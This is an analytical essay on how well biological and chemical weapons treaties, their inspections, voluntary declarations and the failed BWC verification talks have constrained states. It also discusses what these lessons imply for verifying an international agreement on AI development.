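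This disagreement is an example of what political scientists call the selection problem. States choose which treaties to join, and they mostly choose ones that require what they already intend to do. If 100 states join a ban and the only three that want the weapon all cheat, 97 percent of the members still comply, although the treaty has not changed anyone's behaviour. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article that high compliance often means only that a treaty requires little.

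Beth Simmons's study of International Monetary Fund commitments has the same problem. Jana von Stein concluded in 2005 that much of the commitments' apparent effect came from which governments had chosen to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that an effect remained when they compared governments that had been similar beforehand. Nobody can make that comparison for the Biological Weapons Convention, because nearly every state is a member and the few outsiders, such as Israel and Egypt, have unusual security problems.

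Counting known cheats can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, because a secret programme may eventually come to light, but a general who drops the idea after his foreign ministry warns him about the law leaves almost no trace. Governments do seem to fear the consequences of breaking the ban. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and Egypt publicly acknowledged having biological weapons while their programmes were active, and both did so before the treaty took effect. The ban probably has some influence on governments that are only mildly interested in these weapons, but the Soviet and South African cases suggest that it has very little on a government that badly wants them.

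A treaty without inspectors also fails to keep such governments out, because they give up nothing by signing. North Korea joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, but has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members must admit them. It may have other reasons for staying out, but its choices are consistent with the idea that inspections deter states with something to hide.

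### Treaties with inspectors

North Korea joined one treaty with inspections, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1985. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency arrived in 1992, and within months their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused them further access and announced in 1993 that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended that decision, then withdrew in 2003. The State Department considers that North Korea was already violating the treaty when it announced its 2003 withdrawal.

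Inspectors caught North Korea cheating in 1992, 14 years before it tested its first bomb. Other governments used part of that time to negotiate a freeze on its plutonium production, which lasted from 1994 to 2002. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, had run for 14 years under the Biological Weapons Convention when the first defector described it to the West.

Inspectors can also miss cheating. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the agency, whose inspectors mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. In response, the agency drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives it wider access. According to the State Department, the protocol was in force in 142 states by the end of 2024.

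Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed and destroyed. But the government kept some chemicals or made more, and in 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators blamed the government, and Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights. President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

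Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since governments signed the ban in 1993, according to *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), an appeal for money for the OPCW's inspectors. In 2022 the US State Department accused four members of failing to keep their commitments: Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). Inspections also need governments willing to pay for follow-up work, and *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

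Inspections have not stopped determined cheats either. But they have exposed some cheats earlier and led to the destruction of most of Syria's declared arsenal, neither of which the biological treaty has ever achieved.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The biggest difference is how much governments want the technology. If Cross and Carus are right, the biological ban has survived mostly because few states thought they were giving up anything valuable. Nearly every government wants advanced AI, for its economy as well as its army. A ban on training more powerful models would therefore tempt many more members to cheat, and the low number of biological weapons programmes is no reason to expect them to comply. That low number is a better guide to how states would treat narrower rules against things few of them want to do, such as releasing a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons.

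Hiding a violation may be harder in AI than in biotechnology, at least for the largest projects. Cross and Carus place biotechnology in what the political scientist Tristan Volpe calls a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military uses look like civilian ones, it is used throughout the civilian economy, and even costly inspections might miss a violation. Most AI software has the same features. But while a germ weapons laboratory can fit inside a vaccine factory, other governments have a reasonable chance of noticing a data centre large enough to train a frontier model.

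Cheating on an AI ban would need to be exposed sooner than Soviet cheating was, because AI advances quickly. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from its years of cheating, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred both sides. In AI, where the lead is a matter of months, even two years would probably be too long to wait for a defector. Researchers at AI companies change jobs and travel far more freely than Soviet scientists could, which should make leaks quicker, but a government could restrict the movements of anyone working on a secret project.

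Petrovsky's visit in 1972 may be the most useful precedent. He toured a laboratory that had stopped making weapons, but he was not convinced that it had. If the United States paused a training project and invited Chinese officials to look at the data centre, they would see the same racks of machines as if training had continued, and they might well be unconvinced too.

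## Whether voluntary declarations build confidence

Chinese officials touring that data centre would learn more if the United States had already given them a written declaration of its contents, because they could compare the declaration with what they saw. The BWC's confidence-building measures are a yearly exchange of such declarations. When members agreed on the measures in September 1986, the declarations covered only four subjects, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022): laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists.

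Experts from 39 countries designed the forms the next spring, and the first completed forms were due in October 1987. In 1991 the members added questions about biological defence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants, as well as a cover page on which a government can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". In 2011 they dropped the form on contacts between scientists, which is why the current set has no form D, and they have not changed the forms since.

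Most of the weaknesses in the last column come from *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study in which Shearer, Potter and colleagues collected them from diplomats and other experts.

| Form | What it asks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | Much work on dangerous germs needs only a lower level |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | Governments disagree about what counts as defence |
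| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Public websites report outbreaks sooner |
| C | Efforts to publish research and promote its use | Anyone can already search for the papers online |
| E | Laws and regulations | A list of laws does not show how a government applies them |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | A government can omit whatever it has never admitted |
| G | Plants that make human vaccines | Modern plants reveal less about a country's priorities or what it could convert to weapons work |

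### A duty or a favour

Members disagree about whether they have to file the forms. Under the 1986 decision, states "are to implement" the exchange, which sounds like an order, but they do so "on the basis of mutual co-operation". Governments have called the forms "politically binding", but the treaty does not mention them.

Shearer and colleagues found that diplomats disagreed about whether members had to file the forms. Some argued that filing was an obligation because members had adopted the forms by consensus, as they do decisions about their annual dues. Others thought that anything outside the treaty was voluntary. Later conferences did not settle the matter. They "urged and called upon" members to file, as Feakes (2023) points out in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, and a government can turn down a request more easily than an order.

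A government faces no penalty whether it regards the form as a duty or a favour, but one that regards it as a favour may feel freer to choose what to include. Several of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought that governments did this. Some interviewees wanted to make the forms legally binding, while others would accept this only as part of a wider deal that included verification.

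### Who files, and what they leave out

Only 17 states filed in 1987. The number rose to 52 in 1996, fell to 35 in 2003, and first reached half of the membership in 2021, when 92 of 183 members filed. Shearer and colleagues count 104 filings in 2023, but the public could read only 31 of them. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, gives 106 for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024, or about 60 percent of members. In 2025, 108 states had filed by 12 September.

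Training explains much of the growth. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's support unit, told members in August 2025 that the unit had trained 1,888 people from 145 member states since 2022. Over five years, the number of members that had never filed fell from 62 to 35, according to the transcript in *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025). Donations paid for most of this work, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse without them. The rise is welcome, but it mostly shows that more governments have learned to fill in the forms, not that the states under most suspicion have become more open.

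Russia, counting the Soviet Union before it, is one of nine countries that filed declarations every year from 1987 to 2021. The Soviet government filed its first declarations while Biopreparat was developing biological weapons. At the August 2025 meeting, Russia's delegate cited its annual participation and said that it volunteered more information than the forms required. The U.S. Department of State says that Russia has consistently written "nothing new to declare" about its biological defence programmes and has never listed its Ministry of Defence sites.

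China has filed a declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention every year since 1989. It has never declared an offensive programme, or the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the US State Department believes it once produced biological weapons. Its declarations also omit Chinese research on marine toxins. China says it never had biological weapons, so by its own account it had no past programme to report.

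American and UN records of Iran's declarations conflict. The State Department's 2025 report says that since 2011 Iran has filed only in 2016 and 2021, both times incompletely. But the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists Iran among the states that filed in 2025 and in at least three of the past five years. Iran must have filed at least one form that the State Department's report omits. The UN unit receives the forms, so its count is probably more accurate. North Korea has filed once, in 1990, declaring that it had nothing relevant to report.

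The United States has also filed every year. The second part of form A asks about defensive work, but the United States did not declare its copy of a Soviet germ bomb, which The New York Times revealed in 2001. Filing every year is therefore weak evidence that any of these countries is open.

### Few people read the forms

Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews with 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024. Thirty-eight of the participants worked on or with national delegations, and 15 were independent experts. The researchers had invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and the participants came from 24. The researchers sorted the participants' remarks under 73 headings and counted how often each came up. The study reports these opinions without judging whether they are right.

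Most interviewees thought the forms helped a little and could help much more. They said few governments would disclose anything incriminating, or anything others couldn't already find elsewhere. Some mistakes on the forms were innocent, since an official might not know which laboratories qualified, or might translate "biodefence" differently from a colleague abroad.

The study's most important finding is that no institution analyses the forms. The support unit may count them but has no mandate to assess their contents, and even rich governments read them selectively. A government that finds a gap has no routine way to ask about it. It can raise the matter privately or use the treaty's formal consultation procedure, which many would take as an accusation. Language is another obstacle. One interviewee recalled an estimate that human translation of every form would cost about $1 million a year,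 nearly half the treaty's budget. The unit's website has offered machine translation since 2024, but at first only for forms that governments had made public.

This neglect discourages filing. Officials see little use for the forms, so they put less work into them, which makes the next year's set less useful. The support unit found similar neglect in a survey at a 2024 workshop for the officials who handle the treaty in their own countries. Of the about 60 who responded, only 7 percent regularly read other countries' forms, and 59 percent rarely or never looked at them. Yet 77 percent saw value in discussing the forms together.

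Neither sample represents all the members. Seventeen of the 23 delegation interviews at Johns Hopkins were with states that file regularly, and none of the participants named in the study came from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The interviews are good evidence of how the system works for governments that take it seriously, but not of how the least cooperative governments decide what to write.

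The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a dedicated body to analyse data and assess compliance, with a right of appeal for the state concerned. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), negotiators provisionally agreed a passage on the declaration forms in August 2026, but the passage depends on a wider deal at talks due to open on 7 December.

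### Military declarations in Europe

Perhaps the BWC forms build little confidence because states commit to so little under them. States commit to more under the Vienna Document, an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The first version dates from 1990 and the current one from 2011. Like the BWC forms, it is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation.

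Members exchange information about their troops and major weapons by 15 December each year. They also promise to give notice of large exercises, invite observers to the largest, and accept a limited number of inspections. A member alarmed by a neighbour's unusual troop movements can ask for an explanation.

In early 2022 Russia moved troops into Belarus for an exercise called Union Resolve. The State Department found that Belarus did not give accurate and timely notice of the forces gathering there or invite observers from every member. Belarus's Baltic neighbours used the agreed procedure to ask how many troops there were, where they were and when they would leave, but Belarus did not consult them in good faith. Russia refused to take part when Ukraine invoked the same procedure. On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory. These findings come from a government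 that was helping Ukraine, but the invasion confirmed that the neighbours were right to ask.

Russia last sent its annual military data on 15 December 2021, ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. In January 2024 it explained that several members had suspended their own exchanges with Russia because of the war. That was true, but Russia also withheld its data from members that were still sending theirs. Armenia stopped reporting after 2019 and cited its conflict with Azerbaijan. Uzbekistan has sent no military data since 2003, although it was not at war, so not every lapse is a sign of bad intentions.

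In 2022, Russia refused to explain its military build-up around Ukraine when asked to under the Vienna Document's procedures. The refusals were some evidence that the build-up was not an ordinary exercise, which a government would normally have explained. But satellite images had already shown the build-up, and the procedures did nothing to stop it.

Russia has kept filing its BWC forms during its war with Ukraine, probably because declaring "nothing new" does it no harm, whereas accurate figures on its army could help Ukraine. If so, states in a crisis are most likely to keep making the declarations that reveal the least to their rivals.

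### How much a clean form is worth

A declaration can prove little by itself, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 states have hidden weapons programmes and the other 800 are honest. Among the honest states, 80 percent file clean declarations, meaning complete ones that raise no questions, since some lack the staff to do it properly. Among the cheating states, 70 percent file clean declarations, because they have good reason to look respectable. In total, 780 states file clean declarations, and 140 of them, or about 18 percent, have hidden programmes. A clean declaration therefore lowers the estimated chance that a state has a hidden programme only from 20 percent to about 18 percent.

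| Evidence | Cheats remaining | Honest states remaining | Chance that a remaining state is a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A clean form | 140 | 640 | About 18% |
| A clean form, then a visit that finds nothing | 84 | 640 | About 12% |

Clean forms come from 640 honest states and 140 cheating ones, so about 18 percent of the states that submit a clean form are cheating. A clean form barely reduces suspicion because cheating states are almost as likely as honest ones to submit one.

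Suppose that inspectors visit all 780 states and catch 40 percent of the cheats without accusing any honest state. They expose 56, which leaves 84 cheats among 724 states, or about 12 percent. Most of the reduction in suspicion comes from the visits, which would have lowered it to about 13 percent without any forms. Real visits give less clear-cut results, as the 1991 tour of Biopreparat showed.

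A bad declaration is also weak evidence of cheating. In this example, 220 states file one, and only 60 of them are cheating. A bad declaration therefore raises the probability that a state is cheating to about 27 percent, but anyone who accused a state on that basis would still be wrong nearly three times out of four.

Ten clean annual declarations in a row are not ten separate pieces of evidence that a state is complying. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they start each year from the previous year's form, and a state that is cheating can likewise reuse a false declaration that went undetected.

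How much a voluntary declaration builds confidence depends on how much harder it is for a cheating state than for an honest one to file a clean declaration. If only 10 percent of cheating states could do so, a clean declaration would reduce the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 20 percent to 3 percent, without a visit. Declarations should therefore cover things that a government would find hard to fake.

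### What declarations can still do

Declarations are more useful when someone can compare them with other evidence. Nuclear inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration this way in 1992. In Iraq, UN inspectors discovered imports of about 39 tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but they needed only a tiny fraction of that, and the discrepancy helped force Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme in July 1995. Both countries were required to make declarations, and inspectors were there to check them, but evidence from satellites, trade records and defectors can also contradict a voluntary declaration.

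A false declaration is also easier to challenge than no declaration. If a government lists four military laboratories and a defector describes a fifth, others can ask specifically about the fifth. The State Department's complaints about Russia and China rest partly on omissions from their forms. But such omissions are caught only if someone reads the forms, and a government that expects awkward questions may disclose less.

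Completing the forms also helps honest governments, because an official has to find out which laboratories the country has and which ministries oversee them. Several delegations said that this revealed gaps in their own regulations. Filing also tends to become a habit. Of the 128 states that had filed for the first time by 2020, 88 went on to file in at least half of the following years. By January 2022, 129 members had named an official to handle the forms, so other governments at least know whom to contact.

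### An AI declaration

Governments do not yet exchange comparable forms about AI, though companies report on themselves under the G7's Hiroshima process. A form for governments could begin with the six entries below, which are a sketch, not an existing proposal.

| What a state would declare | How outsiders could check it | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centres, with their locations and power supplies | Satellite images, building permits, grid connections | Computing spread over many small sites |
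| Numbers of advanced chips | Manufacturers' sales, export licences | Smuggled chips and some domestic production |
| Training runs above an agreed size | Hardly at all from outside | A secret run in a declared data centre |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Repeating the tests on public models | Models that companies or armies keep private |
| Serious incidents | The records of foreign victims | Incidents that harmed nobody abroad |
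| Relevant laws, the agency in charge and an emergency contact | Reading the laws and calling the number | Whether the agency enforces the laws |

The entry on data centres would be the hardest to fake, at least for the biggest sites. Outsiders could also compare entries with one another. Suppose a government declared 100,000 chips at a site, each drawing about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, for a total of roughly 150 megawatts. If satellite images showed equipment for 600 megawatts, other governments would have good reason to ask what the rest was for, though there could be an innocent explanation, such as a planned expansion.

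Of the items a state might declare, training runs matter most to any agreement on slowing AI down and are the hardest for outsiders to check. A busy data centre may be training a new model or running an old one for customers. Without some form of access, a declaration of training runs would be as hard to verify as Russia's "nothing new to declare".

An annual form would also be too slow. BWC forms cover the previous calendar year and are due on 15 April, so an event in January 2025 did not have to appear until April 2026. That delay is longer than the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models. Governments could update figures on chips and data centres every three months and report serious incidents within days.

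Governments would need the legal power to collect the information. Many officials who handle BWC forms cannot compel other parts of their own government to provide information, and in AI, private companies hold most of it. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, required American developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations. EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. China already makes companies register many public AI services with its internet regulator. The United States might therefore have more trouble than China completing the form, unless Congress passed a law.

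Security officials would object that a public list of data centres could help adversaries choose targets, especially if governments have threatened to sabotage one another's AI projects. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so declaring their locations would reveal little compared with exact chip counts and test results. Governments could publish the locations, give chip numbers in broad ranges, and name the dangers they had tested for without releasing the results.

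Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention suggests paying a small staff to read the forms, compare them with public evidence and send polite questions about any gaps. The staff should publish the questions and answers where governments agree. Removing the "nothing new to declare" box and requiring each government to restate its figures would also help, because copying an old answer is too easy.

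The United States and China could start by themselves, because they have most of the computing power the form would cover. Russia would probably leave out its most important activities, which are military. Iran and North Korea have few or no large data centres to declare, and North Korea's form could be accurate even if mostly blank. An emergency contact and incident reports from both countries would still be useful.

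## Why the talks on verifying the BWC failed, and how each state negotiated

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried twice to add a way to verify their declarations. The first attempt began in 1991 and collapsed in 2001. The second began in 2023, and its last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Both required the agreement of every participating government, including Russia, China and Iran, so they are a good test of whether letting rivals into an agreement lets them block it.

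### From a study to a negotiation

At a conference in September 1991 the United States blocked a proposal to negotiate on verification, because it thought no international inspectorate could reliably tell whether a country was keeping to the ban. The members settled for a study by government experts, known as VEREX. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible verification measures, according to the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993). Some, such as studying satellite images or published research, could be done from a distance, while others, such as interviewing staff and taking samples, required access to a site.

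Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the talks that followed the study, calls its results vague and inconclusive in *The BWC Protocol*. Rosenberg (summer 2001) says in *Allergic Reaction* that members accepted the study's conclusion that some measures would strengthen the treaty. These accounts can both be right, because the experts had found tools that might help but none that could prove that a country was complying.

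President Bill Clinton's administration shared the old doubts about verification but thought that more openness would deter some cheating. With its support, a special conference in September 1994 created a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group. The group's mandate covered four subjects: definitions of terms, confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and measures to carry out Article X, in which members promise the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2023).

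According to Ward, Western governments wanted the compliance measures, Russia made the definitions a condition for negotiating at all, and developing countries insisted on Article X. He thinks this bargain doomed the talks because the consensus rule let each side block progress on the others' subjects until it got what it wanted on its own.

### What the draft would have required

About 55 states took an active part in the Ad Hoc Group, which began meeting in 1995. In March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, tried to break a deadlock by offering a 218-page compromise in place of a much longer text full of disputed passages.

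Under his draft, each state would declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme, such as vaccine plants and some biodefence laboratories. Inspectors from a new international organisation would visit a random selection of these sites. They could not take samples, and the host government would control what they saw. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, members could seek a clarification visit. Serious suspicions could lead to a challenge investigation of a suspect site, an alleged attack or an unusual outbreak of disease.

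Rosenberg explains that routine visits were supposed to raise or remove suspicions, which governments could then pursue with their own intelligence. Nobody expected the visits themselves to find a weapon. She cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who thought a cheating state would prefer to hide its work in an ordinary commercial plant. If inspectors might visit that plant, the state would have to build a secret one, which is riskier and harder to supply.

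### What each government wanted

Most of what follows about Russia, China, Iran and India comes from Ward, whose own government opposed them. He cites their working papers, so his account of what they proposed is fairly solid, but he is often guessing at their reasons, as he partly admits for China and Iran.

| Government | What it pressed for | What the 2001 draft gave it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Few declarations, strong challenge investigations, protection for biodefence and company secrets | Most of this |
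| European Union states | Broad declarations, random inspections and a large organisation, as in the chemical weapons ban | The same structure in a much weaker form |
| Russia | Fixed definitions, permitted quantities of germs, no investigation of disease outbreaks | The treaty's existing definitions; outbreak investigations stayed in |
| China | An end to "discriminatory" export controls, no investigation of disease outbreaks | Guidelines on exports; outbreak investigations stayed in |
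| Iran | Binding rules on technology transfer, and a committee to oversee aid | Guidelines on transfers, and a committee |
| India | Binding export rules, and compulsory consultations before any challenge investigation | Guidelines on exports; no compulsory consultations |

Russia's proposals would have done the most damage to the treaty, which bans holding any amount of a germ or toxin without a peaceful justification. Russia wanted a list of permitted quantities, below which inspectors would presume a laboratory innocent, even though a small sample is enough to start a large production run. It also proposed defining more than a dozen of the treaty's terms, including "biological weapon". A Canadian delegate sarcastically asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the ban because it did not know what the terms meant.

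Russia first wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to authorise challenge investigations. It later proposed barring investigators from considering evidence from defectors. The world had learned about the Soviet programme mainly from the Sverdlovsk outbreak and two defectors, so Russia was trying to exclude the two kinds of evidence that had exposed that programme. Its delegation also repeated the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the outbreak, though President Yeltsin had already abandoned it.

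Iran, India, Pakistan and China focused on export controls. Western governments coordinate their controls on biological equipment through an informal group called the Australia Group, and refuse sales to countries they suspect of seeking biological weapons. The four governments wanted the protocol to abolish such groups. Under their proposal, an exporter would have to accept a buyer's written assurance of peaceful use, and a buyer who was refused could appeal to a panel of experts whose majority decision would be binding. To defend a refusal, the exporter might have to show the panel its intelligence and expose its sources.

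All four countries either had nuclear weapons or, in Ward's view, wanted them, and he suspects that they hoped to weaken controls on nuclear exports next. But Article X does promise exchange, and a country with an honest vaccine industry has reason to resent a refusal it cannot appeal, which could explain at least part of their demand.

The developing countries also wanted technical assistance visits to take priority over inspections. If enough governments had asked for help in a given year, there would have been no random inspections.

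The Western governments also disagreed among themselves. The European Union wanted something close to the chemical weapons ban, while American agencies fought one another over policy from 1995 to 2000. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) counts more than 450 working papers, of which the United States contributed 16, Britain 44 and South Africa 78. Ward and Rosenberg blame different people for the American paralysis, but they agree that it left the West unable to lead.

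### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, President George W. Bush's negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft "even with changes". His speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), gave three main reasons.

Mahley argued first that the draft would catch few cheats. Thousands or even tens of thousands of sites in the United States alone could make biological weapons. States would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only a random few of those. Most visits would also be to countries with big biotechnology industries, and Mahley thought those countries were the least likely to cheat.

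Rosenberg answers that the protocol was never designed to catch every cheat, as Mahley himself had told Congress the previous September. She also blames the United States for much of the weakness it complained about. It had insisted on exempting many biodefence sites, opposed declarations of production plants other than those making vaccines, and got sampling removed from ordinary visits. Her account of who weakened the draft is convincing, but it does not refute the US complaint that the draft was weak.

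Mahley's second reason was secrecy. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and a competitor can learn something even from the layout of a drug factory. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits to the group, and in every case they concluded that inspectors could do useful work without learning secrets. The United States reported none. The chemical weapons ban already exposed some of the same American plants to tougher inspections. But American allies, who had little wish to steal anything, ran most of the trials, so the trials were a weak test of what a Russian or Chinese inspector might learn.

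Six weeks later, The New York Times revealed that the United States had built a copy of a germ bomb and planned to make a strain of anthrax. This suggests another motive. The biodefence work that the United States wanted to protect included projects that other governments might have called violations of the BWC.

The third reason was export controls. Mahley quoted another delegation's demand, made that week, that members dissolve their export control groups once the protocol took effect. Rosenberg correctly points out that Tóth's draft contained only guidelines on exports, which each state could apply as it liked, but Mahley was right that other governments were still asking for more.

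### Who was to blame

Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. In May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and others asked the group to drop the chairman's draft and return to the old disputed text. Iran said there would be no protocol unless it got its way on technology transfer. Russia and China wanted outbreak investigations struck out.

In July, however, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states accepted Tóth's draft as the basis for a final decision in the two days before Mahley spoke, Pearson and colleagues report. Nine governments, including China, India, Iran and Pakistan, had demanded binding export rules in May, so several of them must have been among those accepting the draft. On the day of the rejection, India's ambassador told the group that he still hoped to conclude a protocol (Sood 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*).

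States that accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation had not yet agreed to its terms. China and some developing countries had also objected to the chairman's text near the end of the chemical weapons talks, then won concessions and settled. Something similar could have happened in the BWC talks, and the most likely result was either an even weaker protocol or a deadlock with Russia over disease outbreaks. Ward is right that a good protocol was not achievable. But only the United States rejected the draft outright and ruled out improving it. At the treaty's review conference that December, it also proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the other members suspended the conference for a year.

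American allies were dismayed, and the European Union formally regretted the decision, according to Agence Europe's *Union regrets United States' rejection of draft protocol on biological weapons* (2001). James Leonard, who had negotiated the original treaty for the United States, had told Congress that month that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws (Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). But the objections persisted after Bush left office, and in 2009 Barack Obama's administration also declined to revive the talks.

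The other governments could have gone ahead without the United States, because Article XI of the treaty lets a majority of members adopt an amendment that binds only those who accept it. Pearson and colleagues urged them to finish the protocol while asking the United States to reconsider, but the governments did not try. They probably saw little point in an inspectorate that could not enter the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

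The history of these talks poses a problem for both sides of the argument about inclusion. Rivals used their part in the negotiations to weaken the draft, as people who want to start with trusted states would predict. But the United States, which would lead almost any coalition of trusted states, ended the talks.

### Whether the draft would have caught the Soviet Union

Routine visits alone would probably not have exposed a programme like the Soviet one, which ran for 14 years under the treaty before the first defector described it. Suppose a state declares 100 sites and does weapons work at five of them. Inspectors make four random visits a year and recognise weapons work one time in five when they visit a site where it happens. Each visit then has a 1 percent chance of success (5 percent times 20 percent), and 56 visits over 14 years would have about a 43 percent chance of finding something.

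These numbers are invented, and they overstate the inspectors' chances because they are based on the assumption that the state declares the sites where it is breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union would surely have left out its military sites. But moving the work out of all of Biopreparat's civilian sites would have been expensive and easy to notice.

A challenge investigation had better prospects. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1979, other members could have demanded to send doctors and inspectors to the city. Rosenberg thinks the Soviet Union would have had to refuse, and that the attention might have slowed its later build-up. A refusal would have proved nothing, and the United States already suspected the site by 1980. But a refusal might have led some Western scientists to doubt the Soviet explanation that tainted meat caused the outbreak, which they continued to believe. If the inspectors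 had got in, they might have found the tissue samples and mapped the deaths more than a decade before Matthew Meselson's team did.

So the draft would probably have produced an open confrontation around 1980, though not proof. That assumes the Soviet Union would have agreed to outbreak investigations, which Russia was trying to delete from the draft in 2001. The consensus rule would have let Russia block any text that kept them.

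### The second attempt

The members did not formally discuss verification again for 20 years, according to UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC*. The working group they set up in 2022 had 60 days of meetings over four years. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but that December's session ended with the delegates on page 21 of a 29-page draft, CBW Events reported.

Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would not create inspections. The draft would set up a scientific advisory body, a system to help poorer members, and another working group, which would discuss compliance and verification after the treaty's next review conference in 2027. The members agree on creating this group but disagree about whether everything it proposes must be legally binding and how much of the treaty it should cover. In February 2026 the United States wanted to limit verification to the treaty's core ban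 and the duty to destroy old stocks, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some other governments also wanted it to cover promises of technology exchange.

In August, Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The two countries' ministers had met the week before and promised to work together more closely on the treaty. Russia objected to letting observers speak at meetings. It also wanted the group to consider its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad, having long accused the United States over such laboratories. In February, when most of the group's time had passed, the Russian delegation called the debate a "first reading", a description that the Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, firmly rejected.

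In August, Iran submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, an understandable concern after the war that began in February.

CBW Events' daily reports from August show that the United States objected at least as often as Iran. The United States questioned references to legally binding measures. It opposed letting bodies outside the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into the fund for poorer members, though every other delegation that spoke on the point was in favor. It alone held out against wording on the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts. It also wanted to delete a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists that Chinese and American universities had helped to write. Iran asked for softer wording on the guidelines, but China had already accepted one weakening and refused to go further.

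Guthrie may have named only Iran and Russia because he was referring to blocking the final report, which is different from objecting to a paragraph. But a reader who saw the August objections without the country names would have trouble telling which ones came from adversarial states.

By the end of the August session the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, up from about 75 percent in February. The group is further from success than this figure makes it look, because the remaining passages are the hardest and agreement on each paragraph lapses if the delegates cannot agree on the whole. Some also took back what they had accepted informally. On the first day of the August session, Meyer sent everyone home early and told them to think about whether they wanted to be serious.

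Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun privately discussing moving the work to another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

The final session is due to end on 11 December 2026, so its result is not yet known. On the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI was making biological weapons easier to acquire, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

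### Sanctions as a bargaining demand

The dispute over exports has barely changed between the first round of talks and the second. Diplomats now discuss it as "unilateral coercive measures", meaning economic and trade sanctions that governments impose without Security Council approval. Importing countries want a way to challenge refused export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the final decision. CBW Events describes this as probably the hardest remaining subject, because governments have held the same positions for decades.

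Meyer took it out of the main debate in August and asked India and Norway to look for a compromise. After three days they had agreed on one paragraph about restrictions on transfers. The delegates accepted the paragraph once it did little more than recall earlier conference texts, though part of it remained in dispute.

A sanctioned government has good reason to raise sanctions in such talks, because they are one of the few places where Western governments need its consent, and it loses nothing by withholding it. Western governments have equally good reason to refuse to lift the sanctions, since they would then be selling equipment to the states they most suspect of violating the convention. An AI forum would face the same demand to lift restrictions on chips, which the Chinese delegation already raised at the Geneva talks in 2024.

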